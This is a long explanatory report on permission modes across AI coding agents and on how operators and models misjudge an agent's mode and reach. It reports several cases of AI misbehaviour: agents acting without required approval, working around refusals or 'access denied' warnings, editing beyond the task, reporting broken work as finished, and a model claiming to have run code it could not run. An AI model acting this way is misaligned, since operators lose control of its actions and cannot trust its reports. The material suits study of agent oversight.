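The desktop app reads the same settings files as the terminal but remembers the mode a user last picked for each folder, and that choice takes precedence. Cowork, a general-purpose agent in another tab of the app, has its own set of modes.

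Users can also control a session on their own computer from a phone. In September they couldn't switch to Auto this way, but Anthropic now lists Auto among the choices.

### One project file, two results

The team in the opening example, which wants a plan before any change, has the line `"permissions": {"defaultMode": "plan"}` in its shared project file. A developer asks the agent to rename the field `customer_id` to `account_id` throughout the project and run the tests.

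In the terminal, the developer hasn't specified a mode on the command line, so Claude Code checks the settings files. The project file overrides the developer's personal one, so the session starts with "plan mode on" in the status bar. The agent searches the code for the old name. If it tries to run the tests to see whether they currently pass, the classifier reviews that command. The agent then presents its plan, and the developer can approve it and continue in Auto, approve it and review each edit, or ask for more planning. Claude Code blocks edits to the source until the developer approves the plan.

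In the VS Code panel, the developer has left the extension's own setting empty, has never picked a mode from the menu and has no `defaultMode` in their personal file. The extension doesn't read the project file, so it starts in the built-in default, Auto. The agent edits the files immediately, and because they are in the working directory, neither the classifier nor the developer checks the edits first. The test command goes to the classifier, which will probably approve it. The developer may return to find the rename finished without a plan.

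No error message appears, because each surface has followed its own rules. The extension shows a notice the first time the built-in default puts someone in Auto, and the mode label is always visible. The harm here is small because the extension can rewind file edits. But the team's rule has failed, and developers who work in the terminal have no reason to suspect it.

The starting mode can differ even within one VS Code window. If a developer runs Claude Code in the editor's built-in terminal, the terminal's rules apply, so it starts in plan mode. The plugin for JetBrains code editors also runs in a terminal and behaves the same way. The desktop app should start in plan mode too, unless the developer has already picked another mode for that folder.

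Each developer has to set `claudeCode.initialPermissionMode` to `plan` in their own VS Code settings for new conversations in the extension to start in plan mode. Picking Plan from the menu applies only to the current conversation. The Auto, Manual and "Edit automatically" modes carry over to the next one, so a developer who picks Plan on Monday can find the agent editing right away in a new conversation on Tuesday.

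### What "plan mode on" can mean

An agent's powers can differ between two sessions that are both in plan mode. In a terminal, they depend mainly on how the session started and whether Auto is available.

| Terminal session | Shell commands during planning | File edits during planning | First option for approving the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| bypassPermissions is available | Nearly all run without a check. | They run if the model attempts them. | Continue in bypassPermissions |
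| Auto is available, with standard settings | The classifier reviews them. | Claude Code blocks them. | Continue in Auto |
| Neither is available | The person approves any that aren't read-only. | Claude Code blocks them. | Continue with edits accepted automatically |

The first row can apply even when a session isn't in bypassPermissions. It is enough to use the command-line option that adds bypassPermissions to the modes the developer can switch to later. A cautious developer might reasonably expect this option to change nothing until they select the mode. They would be right in the VS Code panel and in scripted runs, where plan mode keeps its blocks even when bypassPermissions is available.

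The middle row also depends on a setting. If a developer turns off the classifier's role in planning, Claude Code asks about commands that aren't read-only, even though the first approval option still leads to Auto. From 2.1.212 through 2.1.217, Claude Code asked about these commands whether or not Auto was available, unless bypassPermissions was available. Someone who learned plan mode on those versions would expect prompts that later versions don't show.

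### Changes during a session

Approving a plan also changes the mode, and the wording of the option shows which mode comes next. Similarly, when Claude Code asks about a shell command in Manual or acceptEdits, one answer approves the command and switches the whole session to Auto. A developer who wants to get past one prompt can therefore turn off many later ones.

In the terminal, Shift+Tab cycles from Manual to acceptEdits to Plan, and then through any optional modes. If both bypassPermissions and Auto are enabled, the cycle passes through bypassPermissions before reaching Auto. In September, Anthropic said that pressing Shift+Tab again leaves plan mode without approving a plan. In November, it added an exception for when an approval prompt is open and advised pressing Escape first.

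Other changes come from the harness. When repeated blocks pause Auto, a person at a terminal gets prompts again. A scripted run usually has no prompt to return to, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of the task. If an agent in Auto or bypassPermissions tries to delete a critical folder, such as the home directory, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the command. After three unanswered prompts, it immediately refuses further attempts without showing a prompt.

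When an administrator's setting takes a running session out of Auto, the session displays "auto mode disabled by settings". Before version 2.1.251, a running session kept Auto until it ended, so an administrator who disabled Auto in an emergency could have wrongly assumed it had stopped everywhere.

A restart can change the mode too. When a developer reopens a conversation that ended in plan mode in the VS Code extension, plan mode usually comes back. But Anthropic notes that plan mode may be off if reloading the window interrupts the agent during a planning step. The agent then waits instead of continuing, and the developer sees a notice with the reason. The developer has to select Plan again before sending the next message.

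Several of these are indirect mode changes, one of the six features that Leveson and her colleagues linked to mode confusion in aircraft. Claude Code announces many of them, which improves on the cockpit displays that marked a change only by removing a symbol.

### When a sentence counts as a control

A developer can't change the permission mode by asking the agent. But some instructions do affect the review step. In Auto, for example, "don't push" sets a limit that lasts until the developer lifts it in a later message. The agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met.

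Permission works more narrowly than prohibition. A force-push can overwrite the history of a shared branch. Telling the agent "You can force-push" does not authorize one, because the developer has to name the branch as well as the action. Even then, the approval normally covers only one push. A developer who has seen "don't push" work might well expect an equally brief permission to work too.

The effect of an instruction like "don't push" also depends on the mode. In bypassPermissions, no classifier reviews the agent's actions, so the instruction is only a request that the model may or may not follow. A developer who gives the instruction in Auto and later switches to bypassPermissions removes the check that enforced it, even though the instruction remains in the conversation.

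A limit stated in the conversation can disappear when Claude Code compacts a long session, replacing earlier messages with a summary. Cloud sessions compact before the context window is full, so a limit stated at the start of a long cloud task could be lost sooner than the developer expects. Whether the limit survives depends on the summary, and Anthropic doesn't give a figure for how often limits are lost, which is one more reason to use a deny rule.

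### Moving a task between a laptop and the cloud

The terminal command for starting a cloud session creates a new conversation. It normally copies the project from GitHub at the developer's current branch, so the cloud session lacks changes that exist only on the laptop. The desktop app can instead send an existing local session to the cloud.

For large tasks, Anthropic suggests planning locally, saving the plan in the repository and starting a cloud session to carry it out. The cloud session receives the plan but not the conversation that produced it. If the developer said "leave the billing code alone" while planning and the agent didn't write this into the plan, the cloud session won't receive that instruction.

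A cloud session gets whatever the team has committed to the repository, including shared instructions and tool connections. It does not get the developer's personal instructions, tools added only on the laptop, or ordinary logins. It also does not get personal deny rules, because they are in a settings file on the laptop. A developer who followed Anthropic's advice and replaced the instruction "don't push" with a deny rule still needs to put that rule in the repository for the cloud session to have it.

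If the project isn't on GitHub, Claude Code can upload it from the laptop. On macOS and Linux, it leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest they contain passwords or keys. On Windows, it uploads uncommitted changes to every file the project tracks, including these.

Bringing a cloud session back to the terminal, which Anthropic calls teleporting, copies the conversation there. New work in the terminal doesn't appear in the cloud version. If the cloud session has already compacted its history, the terminal receives only a summary of the earlier messages, though the originals remain readable in the browser. A developer could scroll up in the browser, see their own instruction "don't push" and conclude that the limit still applies, even if the summary in the terminal left it out.

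Teleporting also changes what the agent can access. The agent moves from a virtual machine with a restricted network and a credential that works for only one branch to a laptop, where it has the laptop's files, connection and logins. The conversation reads as one continuous task, but an assumption made before the move, such as "this can't touch anything outside the branch", is no longer safe afterward.

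### How other agents divide the same powers

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, more sharply separates what the agent can access from when it needs approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off by default, and on a developer's own machine a sandbox typically confines the agent to the current workspace. An approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask. The desktop app, editor extension and terminal program all run local commands inside such a sandbox, and OpenAI describes prompts mainly as the way to go beyond it. OpenAI notes that automatic review, where available, doesn't change the sandbox's limits. In the cloud, OpenAI runs the agent in isolated containers that it manages, with no access to the user's computer.

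Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* describes the approval model of its agent, Vibe Code, as consistent across the terminal, the VS Code extension and the web, with differences only in how people respond to prompts. The default setting, accept-edits, approves file edits but requires approval for shell commands. Even so, scripted runs, which use the same default, refuse any action that would need approval. A project's configuration takes effect only if the user has marked the folder as trusted, so two colleagues with the same files can have agents that behave differently.

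In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a study of permission systems, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June. They found that ChatGPT's permission controls differed between two modes under the same account and product name. Ordinary chat required explicit approval for every action that a permission policy covered, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, they could not set a permission policy for the browser. Both modes may have changed since then.

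Snowflake, a data company, sells an agent called CoCo that can write code and query a customer's databases. Snowflake's *Permission modes* warns that scripts run unconfined in the terminal and desktop versions unless the user turns on a sandbox for the agent's terminal commands. The version in Snowsight, the company's web interface, runs in a sandbox.

| Agent | Review by default | Reach | Difference between surfaces |
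|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto in interactive terminal and VS Code sessions | The laptop's files and network, or a cloud machine with restricted access | Starting rules, available modes and some labels |
| Codex | Prompts mostly when the agent needs to leave its sandbox | Usually the workspace, with the network off | Local sandbox or OpenAI's containers |
| Vibe Code | Edits run, and shell commands prompt | The user's own account, with a prompt before leaving the working directory | Same approval model, but scripts refuse instead of asking |
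| CoCo | New or risky actions prompt | The local machine and the customer's Snowflake data | Local code is unconfined by default, while Snowsight is sandboxed |
| ChatGPT, as Michael and Roesner tested it | Every covered action prompts in chat | Connected services, or a remote browser in agent mode | No permission policy for the remote browser |

Modes with similar names can work differently in different products. Accept-edits in Vibe Code asks before running shell commands, except for a list of read-only ones, while acceptEdits in Claude Code runs several file-changing commands without asking. Plan mode in Claude Code is one of six permission modes, so leaving it means switching to another. In CoCo, according to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, planning is separate from the approval setting. Clicking "Build" on a finished plan returns CoCo to its working mode and starts the work,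 and how often it asks for approval depends on a setting the user may have chosen days earlier.

A mode that is looser overall can still be stricter about a particular action. CoCo has three approval modes: Default, Auto and Bypass. In Bypass, CoCo skips nearly all approval prompts but still asks before creating an automation, a task that keeps running after the chat ends. In Auto, which is meant to be more careful than Bypass, CoCo can approve an automation itself if it matches what the user wanted.

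### One chat or the whole machine

Even someone who knows the mode can be wrong about how far a change to it extends. Snowflake's approval mode is machine-wide, so switching it in one chat affects every chat in every project on that computer. Snowflake explains this further down the page, but it first says that "Every chat has an approval mode", which suggests that the setting applies to a single chat, as does the control's location in the chat's input box.

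Suppose a user has two chats open. In the first, CoCo is making a repetitive change across many files in a test project, the kind of task for which Snowflake considers Bypass reasonable. In the second, it is working on a production database. If the user selects Bypass in the first chat, they unknowingly apply it to the second as well, where CoCo can then run any database command without asking, including one that deletes a table.

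The May 2026 version of Snowflake's page, written when the product was still called Cortex Code, contains the same two statements. By December, Snowflake had renamed the product and added Auto and the sandbox option, but not a separate setting for each chat. A user who rereads the page after an update to look for new features would also have to notice that chats still don't have separate settings.

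In Claude Code, how long a mode choice lasts depends on the surface. A switch in the terminal affects that session, the desktop app remembers a choice for a folder, and the VS Code extension carries most choices into the next conversation. Some answers to prompts apply more widely. The first time the agent tries to read a file outside the working directory in Auto, Claude Code asks whether to allow it. The user can refuse only that read, in which case Claude Code asks again next time, or block such reads in every later session and every mode.

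## How operators come to misjudge what the agent can do

An operator who doesn't trace all those settings before each task has to rely on easier clues, which are all useful but can each mislead: the product's name, the label on the current mode, how the agent behaved elsewhere, what it reports about itself, and what they can see of its work.

### One name for different products

Microsoft sells businesses an AI assistant called Microsoft 365 Copilot, and uses the name Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook, Teams and a chat window called Business Chat. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the National Advertising Division, part of the US advertising industry's system of self-regulation, examined whether Microsoft's advertising made clear that Copilot's abilities differed between these places. At the time, Copilot could create a document in Word and slides in PowerPoint, but in Business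 Chat it could only reply with text, which the user had to copy into Word or PowerPoint.

Microsoft's website described Copilot as "working seamlessly across all your data". The Division concluded that consumers "would not necessarily understand the differences", partly because Microsoft used one name for everything. It recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose the limits of Business Chat. Microsoft disagreed about what its wording implied but said it would follow the recommendations.

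The ruling concerns the impression the advertising was likely to give, and the Division did not test what users believed. Microsoft submitted some customer feedback that showed no confusion between Business Chat and the other versions. That isn't strong evidence either, since someone who expected slides and got text might paste the text into PowerPoint and never complain.

A Copilot user with this false belief would at least find out quickly, because no slides would appear. When products that share a name differ in what they can access, there may be no such failure to alert the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three products with very different boundaries. The Claude chatbot runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers and can't access files on the user's machine. Claude Code can use that machine's files, shell and network. Cowork runs its commands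 in a virtual machine that can access little more than the folder the user has selected.

Anthropic designed these boundaries partly around the people it expected to use each product. It assumes a typical Claude Code user is a developer who can read a shell command and judge the risk, but it doesn't assume this of Cowork users. A Cowork user who tries Claude Code may therefore get prompts they can't evaluate, for actions that can do much more damage.

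A user who knows that Cowork has a virtual machine may still not know what runs inside it. Anthropic moved locally installed tool servers, which are programs that give the agent extra abilities, out of the virtual machine and onto the user's computer. The user could know that the agent's commands run inside the virtual machine and wrongly assume that these tools do too.

### Misleading labels

A mode's label has to summarize a set of rules in a word or two, and operators may take it as a guarantee. In *Planning-Mode outbreak*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity reported that the agent, with "Planning" on, had twice begun carrying out a plan the user was still refining. The user considered this a bug. Someone replied that "Planning" was a misnomer and that "it really means it thinks harder about its responses".

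If the reply is right, the agent was working as designed and the user had misunderstood the label, but one complaint and one reply aren't enough to confirm this. The user's expectation was still natural, and would usually have been correct in Claude Code, where plan mode normally blocks edits. The reply suggested either setting up a rule or telling the agent "reply only, make no changes". That instruction is only a request to the model, so an operator who relies on it may still be less protected than they think.

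Michael and Roesner found a permission label that would mislead even a careful reader. The Claude chatbot lets users set each action in a connected service to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when that action was set to "Needs approval". In the browser's log, the request carried the tag `approvalRequired: false`. When Michael and Roesner asked why, the model replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic.

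A user who chose "Needs approval" had good reason to expect a prompt, and could rule out automatic approval only by cutting off access to the tool. An unsent draft does little harm, though, and Anthropic may have changed the behavior since.

Cowork had a similar problem with how long a permission lasts. When the agent asked to delete files, a warning suggested that starting a new task would remove the permission. A new task did start without it, but if the user reopened the old task, the agent could still delete files there.

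Permission rules can also look narrower than they are. An allow rule for Python commands seems to cover only one programming language, but a Python script can delete files, send data or start other programs, so the rule permits almost anything. According to Anthropic, 43 percent of active terminal users had a rule of this kind in June 2026, and another 5 percent had explicitly allowed every shell command. The figures don't show how many of the 43 percent knew what they had permitted, though some probably did and wanted fewer prompts.

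### Experience on another surface

Operators also predict what an agent will do from what it, or a similar agent, did last time. Those who use several agents have many chances to get this wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 91.1 percent used at least two and almost three quarters used three or more.

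What a user learns about an agent on one surface can be wrong on another. In ordinary chat, ChatGPT asks before it opens a user's mail, but when Michael and Roesner tested agent mode, it opened Gmail without asking. A user accustomed to ordinary chat would have expected agent mode to ask too, and so would have had less reason to watch the browser.

The same agent could also behave differently at home and at work. While Claude Code's default still depended on the plan, a developer who had learned on a company's Enterprise plan that the agent asks before running a command would have been wrong to expect the same on a personal Pro plan. In October, Anthropic announced that Auto would also become the default in most of its other apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, so people who already knew those apps had to relearn them.

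These are only opportunities for error. Wu and colleagues did not ask whether developers mixed up their agents' rules, and they counted different agents rather than different surfaces of one agent.

### What operators see and what agents report

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how well they understood their agents. The researchers interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then ran a survey that drew 115 usable responses. In the survey, 73.0 percent claimed full understanding of the agent's behavior and 24.3 percent claimed partial understanding, but almost half of the interviewees said they understood it only partially or not at all.

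The format may explain some of this gap. Survey respondents picked an answer from a list, while most interviewees talked about their agents for at least half an hour. Salerno and colleagues also note that people usually overestimate their understanding of a topic.

In the same survey, 72 of the 115 respondents (62.6 percent) expressed doubt about the actions that agents reported taking. Since 84 claimed full understanding, at least 41 must have both claimed it and expressed doubt (84 + 72 − 115). Someone can understand how an agent works in general and still distrust its account of a particular task. They would have some reason to, since 41 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey often saw agents report work as finished when parts were missing or broken.

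Practitioners relied mostly on what they could check themselves. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.9 percent reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0 percent looked at logs or the reasoning the agent displayed. One interviewee said they understood the output and "only observable things".

Reviewing an agent's work is sensible, but it doesn't show what else the agent could have done. If an agent edits three files correctly, the result looks the same whether it had access only to those files or could have erased the whole disk. After fifty such tasks, an operator knows the agent's habits well but still knows very little about its limits. One interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed other projects too.

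Operators also can't easily tell why an agent hasn't asked for permission. Another interviewee, debugging with Codex in a mode that should have prompted for approval, refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee concluded that it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent may instead find an alternative that doesn't break any rule. The interviewee may also have given an earlier approval that covered the whole session, which Codex allows. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still within the limits they had set.

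Operators see less when the agent delegates or runs without permission prompts. One interviewee couldn't tell what the agent's subagents (helpers it starts to do parts of a task) were doing or what instructions they had. Another found individual permission requests easy to understand but lost track of the agent once it was bypassing permissions. A log would help in both cases, but only 20 percent of Wu and colleagues' respondents logged or audited their agents' actions.

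### Believing that the environment is safe

Of the 107 survey respondents whom Salerno and colleagues asked about permissions, 82.2 percent said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3 percent said the same when the scope of access was clearly bounded. Three interviewees also said they paid less attention to requests in a controlled environment. This saves effort and is reasonable as long as the operator is right about the environment.

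An operator who wrongly believes the agent is sandboxed will probably check requests less carefully, just when a mistake would do the most harm. The study did not test this inference. For example, someone used to the sandboxed web version of Snowflake's CoCo might approve a script just as readily in the desktop version, which has no sandbox by default. They could read the prompt, understand the command, and still make a decision that would have been fine only in the web version.

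One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, usually the main disk on a Windows computer, while working in a confined environment. Approving this might waste a few minutes in a disposable virtual machine but could destroy everything on the operator's own laptop, and the request might read the same in both places. The interviewee distrusted all deletions and preferred to do them by hand, which also protects an operator who is wrong about the environment.

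Nobody knows how large this effect is. Survey answers about what people would do don't always match what they do, and Salerno and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone had ever been wrong about a sandbox. If most operators confirm that the sandbox is on before they relax, the effect could be small.

### Reviewing the code but not the actions

Developers may also review an agent's code carefully but not its actions. Of the 105 developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61 percent) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

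Twenty-one percent of developers often approved the reading of secrets and other sensitive files without close review, the lowest share among the seven types of action in the survey. Thirty-six percent often did so for access to the internet, external services or connected tools.

These actions matter because they may leave no trace in the code. An agent can read a password file or send data to an outside service and still produce a change that looks perfect. A developer who reads every line may feel that they have checked everything the agent did. Wu and colleagues asked developers about their habits, not their reasons, so the survey can't show how many think this way.

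Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, less often approved four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. But of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

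Both surveys rely on volunteers' self-reports. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts, social media and Reddit, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and about 64 percent of their respondents lived in the United States. They didn't ask about allowlists, so they can't tell which actions a developer had approved in advance. Approving a familiar, harmless command without a close look also isn't necessarily a mistake.

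### Inattention or a mistaken belief

An operator who approves a harmful command may have misjudged what it would do, or may not have looked at it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate at 97 percent.

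A high approval rate doesn't prove that operators are inattentive. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, an attentive operator will approve 97 of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. This contrast suggests that users may review commands less carefully than plans, but people often have their own ideas about how to design a program, which gives them more reasons to reject a plan than to reject a single command.

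Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is better evidence. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Once in each session, the permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue would produce a decline like that, but it doesn't explain why about 83 percent approved the command even early on. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them. Some may have believed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do real damage. If so, part of the result reflects that belief rather than inattention. Anthropic published the experiment to support making Auto the default, which is another reason to want an independent repeat.

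Some operators may pay less attention to prompts because they supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used the agent around ten times. Anthropic interprets this to mean that newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

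The interruptions suggest that experienced users are watching, but they don't show that these users know what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that doesn't stop for approval also gives people more occasions to interrupt it, and the most common reasons for interrupting had little to do with permissions. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent, the user was adding missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic has since warned that this kind of supervision can fail too, because it works only if users have the skill and attention to notice when the agent goes off track.

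*SWE-chat* (2026), a separate study of real coding sessions, found that Claude Code users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, which is closer to Anthropic's figure for newcomers. Although users interrupted or pushed back on 50.2 percent of prompts, most of this was pushback against something the agent had already done or said. Such pushback can correct bad code but comes too late to stop a deletion.

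Inattention and mistaken beliefs should produce different patterns of error.

| Situation | If the operator wasn't paying attention | If the operator had a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Many prompts have already appeared in the session | Errors become more common. | Errors change little. |
| The operator has just moved to a surface with different rules | Errors change little. | Errors become more common. |
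| The operator has to stop and reread the prompt | They usually notice the danger. | They usually approve it again. |
| Someone tells the operator the actual mode and reach | The decision changes only if this makes them look again. | The decision changes. |
| The agent acts without a prompt | They knew it could. | They are surprised. |

Anthropic's experiment covers only the effect of earlier prompts. Wu and colleagues propose testing whether developers review requests less closely as requests accumulate in a session, and whether people who watch and interrupt the agent pay less attention to its requests.

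They also suggest testing whether a preview of an action's effects leads to better decisions. An improvement could be hard to interpret, because a preview might work by attracting attention or by correcting a false belief about what the action can reach. To separate the two, researchers could show a comparison group an equally eye-catching prompt with no new information.

### Mode awareness across surfaces

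No study has yet directly measured whether operators know what mode an agent is in and what it can reach as they move between its surfaces. That would require comparing an operator's belief with the agent's actual settings at the same moment. Salerno and colleagues asked about understanding of agents' behavior in general and can't compare their survey responses by tool, so their results don't show whether the 73.0 percent who claimed full understanding knew their permission mode. The study by Wu and colleagues has the same gap. Anthropic's usage data record what people clicked but not what they believed.

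In the surveys, practitioners can report how confident they feel, what makes them relax, and what information they feel they lack. One interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study wanted a permanent place to see which permissions are active. This suggests a need for such a display, but it doesn't show how often people are wrong about permissions without one.

A direct study would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could give developers similar tasks in a terminal and a code editor, stop them at unexpected moments, and ask what the agent could do next without approval and which files, networks and accounts it could affect. They could then compare the answers with the agent's actual settings, much as Sarter and Woods did with pilots in the simulator.

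## How the model comes to misjudge what it can do

The model has to work out its mode from its training and the text it receives, either of which can be wrong or out of date. It cannot check the status bar as a developer can.

### Where a model learns about its powers

The harness normally sends the model a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and expected inputs. A tool called `edit_file` suggests that the agent can edit files, but its definition may omit that each edit needs approval or that a sandbox protects some folders.

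System instructions come before the conversation and set out the agent's role and rules. Some of these rules used to come from training. OpenAI once trained its models to follow a single policy on when to ask for confirmation while operating a computer. With GPT-5.4, it moved the policy into the system message, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI can now update the policy quickly, and developers can write their own. But the same model may then have different confirmation rules in two products, and it has to read the system message to know which ones apply.

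Models differ in how much they depend on such text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated workplace tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions was 38.0 percent without the confirmation policy and 7.4 percent when it could read the policy. Astra's rate fell only from 6.8 to 4.3 percent.

The harness can also insert a notice during the session, for instance when the user switches modes. Earlier messages usually stay in the conversation, including the model's own statements about what it could do at the time.

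Error messages come from an actual attempt, so they are often the best evidence of a limit, but they can be ambiguous. "Access denied" may mean that the agent must not do something, or only that one method is blocked. In OpenAI's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around such warnings in 64 percent of runs, and Astra in 19 percent. Both models had seen the warnings, so this is closer to breaking a rule than to mode confusion.

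Finally, models keep habits from training. A model that could run code throughout training may write as though it still can on a surface where the harness gives it no tool for that.

### When the channels disagree

Suppose a developer opens a session in a read-only mode and asks why an invoice shows the wrong date. The agent finds the bug and suggests a fix. The developer switches to a mode that allows edits and asks the agent to apply the fix. The harness changes the setting but, because of a separate bug, doesn't send the model a notice of the new mode.

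| Channel | What the model reads | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | "In read-only mode, answer questions but do not change files." | It depends on the mode. |
| Tool definitions | `read_file`, `search`, `edit_file`, `run_command` | Editing is possible. |
| Mode notice from the start of the session | "This session is in read-only mode." | Editing is forbidden. |
| The model's earlier reply | "I can't edit files here, so please paste in this line." | Editing is forbidden. |
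| The latest message | The developer's request to apply the fix | The developer expects an edit. |
| Error messages | None, because the model hasn't tried to edit anything | Nothing |

The harness would now allow the edit, but a model that relies on the old notice will refuse. Its refusal adds to the conversation another statement that it can't edit. Because it never tries, it never gets a result showing that the edit works.

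The opposite mistake is easier to correct. If the developer switches from editing to read-only and the model misses the change, it finds out from the error message when it tries to edit and the harness blocks it. This works only if the harness enforces the mode, which Claude Code doesn't always do with plan mode.

The developer could tell the model that the mode has changed, but vendors train models not to let users override higher-ranking instructions. OpenAI created examples of conflicting messages and used them to train o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages, according to the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025). By September 2026, Astra resisted 99.99 percent of attempts to override higher-ranking instructions in OpenAI's automated tests.

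This training protects the agent from users who try to talk it out of its rules. It may also make an outdated system message harder to correct, because the model gives that message priority over the user, who can see the real mode. However, OpenAI's tests involve attempts to break rules and don't show how a model treats an honest factual correction.

### The Cursor mismatch

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, ran into almost exactly this problem in early 2026. The agent can edit files and run commands in Agent mode, but it can only read files and answer questions in Ask mode.

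In March, a user of Cursor's terminal program posted a bug report titled *Cursor CLI Agent mode appears enabled, but assistant remains stuck in Ask/read-only*. The agent was helping to tune noise suppression for a live microphone. The chat appeared to be in Agent mode, but the agent kept replying that it was in Ask mode, so the user had to copy and run each command by hand. Telling the agent that Agent mode was on didn't help at first.

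Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that this was a known issue. The mode shown on the screen could differ from the one in the model's system prompt, and this happened in both the editor and the terminal.

Several more users described the problem in *GPT-5.4 thinks its in ask mode even in agent mode*. It typically appeared after they had switched from Agent to Ask and back within one chat. One agent stopped partway through making changes and said it was in Ask mode. Another accepted the user's correction the first time but refused later in the same chat, repeating that its system instruction took priority. A staff member replied in the thread that the problem also affected other models.

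The clearest example of a model overruling its user is in *Cursor is in Ask mode even though Agent Mode is selected*. When the user pointed out that the chat was in Agent mode, the model answered that the system state was Ask mode, "which I'm required to obey even if you say 'agent'". The user had to start a new chat and lost the old one's context.

Staff confirmed the mismatch in all of these threads and in *Agent mode and model not always what they say they are*. They recommended starting a new chat in Agent mode, or telling the model that it was in Agent mode and should edit the files. They later announced that an update had fixed the problem, and one user reported that it had not recurred since version 3.

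If the staff's explanation is right, the model understood its instructions but misjudged what it could do. When one sentence from the user got the model to edit, the harness must already have been allowing edits, and only the model's false belief had prevented them. When the sentence didn't work, the users' reports don't show whether the harness would have allowed an edit.

The immediate effect was wasted time and usage fees. A less obvious problem is that operators who use the workaround learn to tell an agent it has more power than its instructions allow. This is harmless when the operator is right about the mode, but if the operator is wrong, the same sentence could push the agent past a limit that the harness doesn't enforce.

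### Trying to write in a read-only mode

Other Cursor users reported the reverse. One had selected Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model and is unrelated to Claude Code's Auto mode. According to the user's report, *Auto model misidentifies Ask vs Agent mode and attempts write actions*, the model said it was in Agent mode when the chat was in Ask mode. It kept trying to create and change files, and failed each time because Ask mode doesn't support writing. The user said another model, Claude Opus 4.5, identified the mode correctly.

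Staff called this a known issue too and said they were working on a fix, but they didn't explain what caused the issue. The model may have received the wrong mode or ignored the right one. The other model answered correctly, which suggests that this one ignored the right mode, but the harness may not have sent both models the same text.

In January 2026, another user complained in *Agent doesn't realize what mode it's on* that the agent had begun trying to change code in Ask and Plan modes. This user had started adding the current mode to the end of every prompt. Nobody from Cursor confirmed the problem in that thread. One of the people stuck in Ask mode also said the opposite often happened, but Cursor didn't confirm that either.

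All of these are users' accounts. The staff replies establish that both problems existed, but not how common they were.

### Claiming to use a tool that isn't there

In Cursor, the model was wrong about permission. A model can also be wrong about whether a tool exists at all.

In the best-known early case, a prerelease version of o3 often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested the model and published its findings in April 2025 in *Investigating truthfulness in a prerelease o3 model*. In 71 transcripts, the model claimed to have run code on a laptop.

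Transluce proposed several causes but couldn't test these hypotheses without access to OpenAI's training. OpenAI had trained o3 with tools, so a conversation without them was unfamiliar. Training that rewards correct final answers may encourage guessing, and pretending to run code may help a model work through a problem. OpenAI's system also discarded the model's private reasoning from earlier turns. When a user asked how it had reached an answer, o3 no longer had that reasoning and may have invented a plausible account.

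Later that year, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested part of this explanation on a model they could train themselves. *The Reasoning Trap* introduces SimpleToolHalluBench, a set of tests based on 296 tools, with two requests for each tool that require it. In the no-tool task, the request names a tool to use, but the model has none. In the distractor task, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both tasks is to say that the necessary tool is missing.

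In the main experiment, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, to use tools. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. One version had to reason in writing before it acted, while the other acted directly.

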